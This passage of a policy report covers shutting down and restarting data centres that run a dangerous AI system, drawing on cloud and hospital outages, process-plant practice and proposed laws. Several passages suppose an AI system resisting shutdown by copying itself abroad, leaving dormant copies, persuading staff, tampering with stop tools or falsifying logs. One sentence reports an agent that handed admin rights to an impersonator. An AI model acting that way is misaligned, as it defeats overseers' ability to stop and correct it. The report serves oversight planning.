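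The overload lasts because the service keeps answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting. If it skipped those, it could complete 100 live requests a second while 80 new ones arrived, and it would catch up. Engineers can end the overload by emptying the queue, which lets the service restart with a load it can handle. They could also turn customers away, but because each request is attempted four times, the queue would shrink only if they let in fewer than 25 new requests a second.

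Something similar happened in Virginia, except that the repeated attempts came from AWS's own software. That software must hold a temporary lease on a physical server before it can start a customer's virtual machine there. It renews the lease by checking in every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back at 2.25 a.m., the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out. It put the timed-out attempts back in the queue and tried again.

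AWS calls the result "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4.14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the affected machines, which emptied the queues. The software had renewed every lease by 5.28.

A backlog of network settings then left new virtual machines without working connections. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed these machines. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which then took working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped these removals at 9.36 by switching off the automatic failover. The main outage ended at 2.20 p.m., so about four-fifths of it came after engineers had restored the database.

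AWS now plans to test this recovery process at scale and to limit incoming work when queues get long. These changes are sensible, but they address a failure AWS has already seen, and an operator restarting a whole site for the first time might encounter a different failure.

Physical damage caused the long recovery in London. Both data centres had cooled to normal temperatures by 5.20 p.m., but disks at St Thomas' kept failing until about 10 p.m. The storage was arranged in groups of 20 to 22 disks, and each group could survive the loss of only two. More disks broke while engineers were trying to rebuild the groups.

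Staff at Guy's had begun a controlled shutdown when their cooling failed, and that data centre was operational by 9.15 the next morning. St Thomas' never lost its cooling completely, but its storage broke down while still running. The comparison is imperfect because the equipment at St Thomas' was old and the air unusually dry, but it suggests that an orderly shutdown can do far less damage than trying to keep overheating machines running.

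Even undamaged machines can take a long time to return to service. Thirteen days after the Daejeon fire, the government had restored 193 of the 709 systems. At least 358 of the 551 systems that officials had switched off as a precaution, or about two-thirds, were therefore still down. Recovery was slow partly because staff had to clean dust from the fire out of computer rooms before using them again. The centre also lacked recovery priorities, and ten of its 58 most urgent systems took more than four weeks to restore. A clean site with a good plan should recover much faster, but a government that lifts a shutdown order after a few hours should not promise hospitals that everything will work within the next hour.

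### Does an AI-only site matter less?

None of the three well-documented outages involved a site that did only AI work. The harm from closing an AI data centre would depend on whether it was training a model or serving users, and on what else ran there.

| Type of site | Who loses service | What they lose | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | The developer | Time, and work done since the last saved copy | Frequent saving |
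| Serving site | Users of its models | Answers, and tasks that AI agents had not finished | Spare capacity elsewhere, or another company's model |
| Mixed cloud region | Customers of many kinds | Databases, logins and ordinary software, as well as AI models | Working copies in another region |

A training campus is the easiest to interrupt. Take 50,000 accelerators at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. If the developer saves the model every hour, a sudden stop destroys half an hour of work on average, worth

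*50,000 × 0.5 × $2 = $50,000*.

Idle machines would cost the developer and its investors another $2.4 million a day. Hospitals would be affected only if the campus also did other work.

Closing a serving site has a more immediate effect, which can spread to other sites. Suppose a company serves its model from four equal sites, each 80 per cent busy. If a government closes one, the other three receive enough requests to fill 3.2 sites, which is 107 per cent of their capacity. Retries could then push them into the kind of overload described above, including sites in countries not involved in the order. The company would have to keep every site below 75 per cent busy to absorb the loss of one. With demand for AI computing already above supply, it may be reluctant to leave that much capacity unused.

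A region that runs both AI and ordinary software is the most dangerous to close, because services that have nothing to do with AI depend on it. Other sites can also have dependencies that their labels don't show. A campus labelled as training-only might host the login system for the developer's other sites, and a serving site might need a database in a general cloud region. An auditor tracing dependent services should therefore check which control systems the site provides and uses, as well as what its accelerators are doing.

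How much losing AI models would harm essential services is much less certain. About 60 per cent of US critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI, according to the American Security Project, which advocates more protection for data centres. It also counts more than 440 "high-impact" public-sector uses, in which an AI system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects citizens or national security. More than half of federal agencies are adopting AI agents.

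These survey figures measure adoption and do not show how much organisations depend on the models they use. An office that uses a model to draft letters can go back to typing them, but an emergency service that has let a model take over its dispatching may not be able to cope without the model if it no longer has enough trained dispatchers.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 is the closest thing to a real test of a shutdown. But other companies' models were still running, so many customers could have switched. They would have fewer alternatives if a government closed several companies' serving sites at once.

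For now, there is far stronger evidence that hospitals depend on ordinary software than on AI models. Shutting down an AI-only site would therefore do less harm than shutting down a region that also runs ordinary software, provided that nothing else relies on the site's control systems. This difference will shrink as AI agents take over more work. Perez recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Regulators could check whether an essential service has them by asking it to run for a day with its AI models switched off.

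## Shutting down and restarting in stages

Shutting down a data centre does much less harm to hospitals, hardware and the grid if staff have time to prepare than if it stops suddenly. For decades, operators of refineries and chemical plants have been legally required to plan such shutdowns. Data centre operators already practise parts of the process, such as failover, but none of the AI governance instruments that Perez examined sets out the order of steps for stopping a system.

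### How a process plant stops

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. If someone abruptly cuts the power or closes a valve, the reaction may run out of control or toxic gas may escape, the kind of accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in an order that engineers worked out beforehand, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. It ends in a "safe state", defined in advance, in which the material is no longer at risk of escaping or reacting uncontrollably.

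Several layers of protection back up the sequence. Operators respond to alarms first. If a reading crosses a set threshold, an automatic system closes valves and takes the plant to its safe state. Engineers commonly design this system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards safety. If the automatic system fails, relief valves and physical containment remain.

The law also protects the shutdown sequence. When an American court halts imminently dangerous work, its order cannot exclude the people needed to stop the work "in a safe and orderly manner". After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge order one. A similar rule would help at a data centre, where a junior engineer might notice strange network traffic long before a manager.

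These arrangements can still fail. In 2014 a gas release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, after control room staff blamed a familiar fault for the pressure alarms. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An AI system that had broken into a data centre's management software might also interfere with the tools for stopping it, so those tools need their own credentials and network.

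### What a safe state would be for a data centre

A machine can still be dangerous after it has stopped. On 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died.

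A data centre could have a similar weakness if staff block its outside links by changing the settings on a network switch. After a power cut, the switch may reload its old settings and open the links again. Unplugging the cables avoids this. Unlike a process plant, a data centre also keeps its machines running automatically when it loses grid power.

No AI law defines a safe state for a data centre. For a site running a dangerous AI system, a reasonable definition would have five conditions:

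- The system cannot act, and no scheduled job or saved password can restart it.
- Staff have cancelled its unfinished instructions, or warned the people who might carry them out.
- Essential services are running elsewhere, at least at an agreed minimum level.
- Investigators have copies of the evidence that the system cannot change.
- The equipment is cool, and nothing will switch back on when power or network links return.

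The second condition matters because an AI agent's work can continue after the agent is shut down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping one component from stopping the process it belongs to. If an agent has already ordered a bank transfer, switching off its servers does not recall the money. Perez suggests that the law require a delay before some actions become irreversible, which would leave time to cancel the transfer.

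The whole building may not need to be powered down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes unplugging particular chips or servers while the rest of the site keeps its power. Cameras or physical inspections could confirm that they were off. The paper also recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres, which would make closing a whole site less harmful.

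### A shutdown sequence

The table gives a possible order for stopping a whole site, inferred from industrial practice, earlier outages and the way the equipment works. No operator is known to have used it against a dangerous AI system.

| Step | Why it comes at this point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrict the suspect system | It affects few other customers and may end most of the harm | Established practice for compromised accounts, inference for an AI system that resists |
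| 2. Cut outside access | The system may have accounts or copies that staff missed | Established for single computers, inference for a whole site |
| 3. Move essential services | Their servers and data are still working | Failover is established, but moving many customers by government order is inference |
| 4. Save state and evidence | Switching off erases working memory | Saving customers' work is established, preserving an AI system's memory is inference |
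| 5. Reduce load with the grid operator | Power stations need time to adjust | Tested in trials, inference for an AI emergency |
| 6. Stop the servers | Customers and investigators have what they need | Established practice |
| 7. Stop the cooling | Servers produce heat until they are off | Inference from how the equipment works |

Restricting the system means acting on both the model and the program that directs it. If the provider stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a cloud provider stops only the program, someone can start it again elsewhere. Perez identifies six places to intervene, from the model to the power supply, and none of them stops everything. Staff should therefore revoke the program's credentials, pause the model's copies and cancel scheduled jobs. They should do this within the same minute if they can, because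 a gradual restriction could warn a capable system that people were trying to stop it.

Cutting off outside access conflicts with moving essential services, because a hospital's records cannot reach another site without a network link. An operator could keep one narrow route open for named services and monitor its traffic. If the suspect system might use that route, officials would have to choose between closing it and letting the hospital finish its transfer. They would not face this choice if the hospital already kept a working copy elsewhere at all times.

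Copying evidence takes time as well. Take a model that runs on 64 accelerators in eight servers. Suppose each server has 3,200 gigabytes of working memory, including its accelerators' memory, and can copy 5 gigabytes a second. If all eight copy at once, they need

*3,200 / 5 = 640 seconds*,

or about 11 minutes. Copying the memory of a site with 50,000 accelerators would produce 20 million gigabytes, which would take more than five hours even if the storage could accept 1,000 gigabytes a second. Investigators should therefore choose the suspect machines and a few closely connected ones.

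Somebody also has to coordinate the companies. Perez proposes a plan, agreed before an AI system goes into use, that binds every company needed to stop it. The EU's AI Act mostly sets the order in which companies must notify one another, and does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. A shutdown plan should name one person to receive confirmation that systems have stopped and decide whether to start the next stage.

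Customers need to hear from that person too. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw little response, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a data centre's customers might respond to an unexplained outage by starting copies of their software wherever they could, which would overload other sites and might revive the suspect program.

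### Ramping down a gigawatt

Suppose a 1-gigawatt campus agrees with its grid operator to reduce demand by 50 megawatts a minute. The reduction takes

*1,000 / 50 = 20 minutes*.

Staff can stop the dangerous system at the start of those 20 minutes, then reduce the rest of the load gradually. A copy of the large model in the earlier examples uses 128 kilowatts, about 0.013 per cent of the campus's demand, so stopping it at once would not noticeably affect the grid.

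This depends on knowing where the system is. Suppose investigators know only that it is in one of ten equal halls, and staff shut the halls one after another. They would reach the right one after 11 minutes on average and 20 at worst. An operator that still trusted its scheduling software could instead pause every customer's job and run meaningless calculations to keep electricity use steady. Potentially dangerous computing would stop within seconds, while power use could still be reduced gradually to protect the grid.

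On a large grid with healthy reserves, officials could shorten or skip the ramp if every minute mattered. The Eastern Interconnection survived the sudden loss of almost four times as much load in July 2026. On a small grid, a sudden stop could cause a blackout. The operator and the utility should therefore agree on an emergency ramp as well as a normal one.

### Speed against order

A slower shutdown gives the harm more time to grow, while a faster one disrupts more services. As an illustration, suppose the harm grows by *h* dollars a minute and a shutdown lasting *t* minutes causes disruption costing *K/t*. The total cost is

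*C(t) = h × t + K/t*.

The cost is lowest when one more minute would add as much harm as it saves in disruption. This happens when *h = K/t²*, so the best duration is

*t = √(K/h)*.

If *K* is 400 million dollar-minutes, the best shutdown takes 20 minutes when the harm grows by $1 million a minute and 2 minutes when it grows by $100 million a minute. The table shows the cost of choosing the wrong duration.

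| Harm per minute | Total cost of a 2-minute shutdown | Total cost of a 20-minute shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $202 million | $40 million |
| $100 million | $400 million | $2,020 million |

Small errors matter much less. A shutdown that takes twice or half the best time causes losses only 25 per cent above the minimum, so officials who misjudge the harm by a factor of four still do reasonably well. They need to distinguish a slow fraud from a fast attack on power stations, but a rough estimate of the harm is enough.

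The example also supports isolating the site early. Suppose isolation takes one minute and reduces the harm from $100 million a minute to $1 million. That minute costs $100 million, and the shutdown can then take 20 minutes and cost another $40 million. The total is $140 million, compared with $400 million for a 2-minute shutdown without isolation. These figures leave out the disruption caused by the isolation itself.

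The formula omits a great deal, most seriously irreversible harm. If a system copies itself to another country in the third minute, the rest of the sequence becomes much less useful. Officials could allow for this roughly by adding the expected loss to *h*. A 0.1 per cent chance each minute of a $100 billion disaster adds $100 million a minute. But nobody would know that probability with any confidence, and deaths are hard to value in dollars. Disruption also falls in jumps as the shutdown is spread over more time. If a hospital needs 12 minutes to switch to its backup, a shutdown staged over 11 minutes may help it no more than one staged over 5.

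The cause of the emergency also affects the choice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which AI systems might interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately works against them. It recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. These act and reset quickly, so a false alarm does little harm. Against an adversary, it recommends deliberate, authorised steps of increasing severity, which stay in place until somebody verifies that the danger has passed.

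Officials may not know at first which kind they face, so a sensible compromise is to let an automatic breaker make the first cut but require a person to approve the reset. Barnett and colleagues also propose circuit breakers in the systems that AI might disrupt, such as power grids and stock markets. These would limit the damage even if the data centre took an hour to stop. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know society can withstand it. In the formula, better backups lower *K*, which makes a faster shutdown acceptable.

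### Who decides that the cause is gone?

Aviation has the best-developed model for a restart. On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, once it had specified the repairs, and each aircraft had to complete them "before further flight". The aircraft returned when there was proof that the risk had been removed. Perez points out that the order set no end date and did not require the accident investigation to finish first.

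The decision to restart a data centre should be divided into more parts, because it would be absurd to keep a hospital's records offline for 20 months. The site operator can certify that the building is ready, and the grid operator can approve the return of its load. Cloud providers and outside security investigators can check other customers' machines. The suspect AI system should need separate approval from independent evaluators who have seen the evidence. Its developer knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in switching it back on, so the developer should supply the repair and the test results but not be their only judge. The return of Anthropic's Fable 5 in July roughly followed this pattern.

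Removing an adversarial system could be harder than repairing an aircraft. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade people to help it return. If officials lift the restrictions before removing it, they recreate the original danger. Investigators would have to search storage, scheduled jobs and backups, since a backup made after the intrusion could restore a hidden copy along with the customer's data. They could never prove that no copy existed anywhere, so officials should let a site reopen once its own machines are clean and its operator can quickly isolate the site again.

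Officials should also avoid keeping every similar site closed just because one was dangerous. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A district court blocked it, faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A long blanket closure of data centres could drive away customers who had nothing to do with the incident.

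### Bringing services back

The restart largely reverses the order of the shutdown. Cooling comes first because servers restarted in a hot room could fail again. Power comes next, then internal networks and the tools for managing the site. *ActionNex* (2026), a paper on software that recommends actions during cloud outages, includes a sample instruction to check that environmental conditions are stable after a thermal shutdown before recovering the main platform. The instruction illustrates how the software works and is not evidence from a documented outage.

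The services that other software needs, such as logins, network addresses and databases, come next. Hospitals and payment systems should follow, then ordinary customers, then AI serving and training. The suspect system comes last, if it returns at all. A service that already works at another site can wait, since moving it back risks another failure.

The operator has to limit electricity and user traffic separately. At 50 megawatts a minute, the gigawatt campus would need at least 20 minutes to return to full demand, but essential services that use 5 megawatts could return in the first minute. Traffic could start at 10 per cent of its normal level and double every ten minutes as long as the service stayed stable, reaching full volume after 40 minutes. The traffic limit should count retries as well as new requests, because retries alone can overload a service that has just recovered.

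Staff also need to know when to stop the restart. The right response depends on what has gone wrong.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| An unexplained outgoing connection, or a copy of the suspect system | Isolate the site again and preserve the evidence |
| Grid voltage or frequency outside the agreed limits | Hold demand steady, or reduce it as the grid operator directs |
| Rising temperature in a data hall | Stop adding servers there and begin a controlled shutdown if it continues |
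| A growing queue of requests | Admit less traffic and clear out requests whose senders have stopped waiting |
| A missing confirmation from the person checking a step | Stay at the current step |

British railways once used a similar rule for missing confirmations. A driver whose train set off a warning detonator on the track had to stop, and under the 1898 rule book he had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

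### Restart duties in existing proposals

The table compares what the main proposals would require before a restart.

| Proposal | Status | Condition for restarting | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 | British amendment, never put to a vote | Incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US bill | None | Not specified |
| Perez's emergency orders | Idea | Conditions written into each order | A person named in the order |
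| *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* | Idea | Evidence that resuming training would not pose intolerable risks | The project's board |
| Gruetzemacher's framework | Idea | Removal of the threat | Not specified |

The condition in NC12, as UK Parliament published it, applies to the whole data centre. Read literally, it could keep a hospital's servers off while the operator finished a report about another tenant's AI model. Ministers could avoid this with regulations that let unaffected parts of a site reopen earlier.

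Under the American bill, the company would carry out the shutdown, and the government would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency. In practice, the company would therefore also control the restart.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a single large project to build advanced AI, in which any staff member could trigger a pause but longer pauses would need more senior approval. Staff could then stop work quickly on weak evidence, and a mistaken pause would be harder to prolong. Before training resumed, technical teams would have to present the project's board with a safety case, a reasoned argument supported by evidence. Because the board would be judging its own project, a government would also need an outside reviewer.

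Perez wants emergency orders to expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. An expiry date protects companies from officials who forget an order or are afraid to lift it. But it conflicts with Gruetzemacher's rule, because a dangerous system could return once the deadline passed. A law could let orders on other customers' machines expire but require proof of safety before the suspect system restarts. Courts could review the suspect system's shutdown regularly so that the developer is not shut out indefinitely.

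### What drills could measure

A drill should produce measurements as well as a record that it took place. The most useful ones would be:

- minutes from sending an order to verifying it and pausing the named system
- whether an outside tester can still reach the isolated machines
- minutes until a hospital or bank reaches its agreed minimum service elsewhere
- the actual reduction in megawatts each minute, compared with the agreed ramp
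- whether an independent investigator can reconstruct events from the saved evidence
- the time and number of staff needed for a restart, including any steps they had to repeat

Perez recommends setting the minimum service by sector. A hospital might have to show that it can still triage patients, and a bank that it can authorise payments. The authority that orders the shutdown should take part too, using only equipment that would still work if its own cloud services were also stopped.

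Some drills should include forged orders. An operator that obeys every order within a minute would score well for speed but could be as easy to deceive as an AI agent Perez describes. That agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a procedure is reliable. If an operator ran a drill every three months for five years and all 20 succeeded, the procedure could still fail in up to about 14 per cent of cases (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95 per cent confidence). After 100 successes in a row, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. Operators could collect results faster by practising on a few racks every week. They could also stop a whole hall perhaps once a year, since problems with cooling, staffing and the grid may appear only at that scale.

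The results would also be too optimistic if everybody knew what to expect. A better exercise would have a team play the AI system by falsifying logs, using a forgotten account and offering plausible reasons to wait. Staff would have to decide for themselves whether to stop the machines. Such decisions can be difficult even for trained people. Pilots, for example, must abandon a landing if their approach becomes unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites found that they do so only about 3 per cent of the time.
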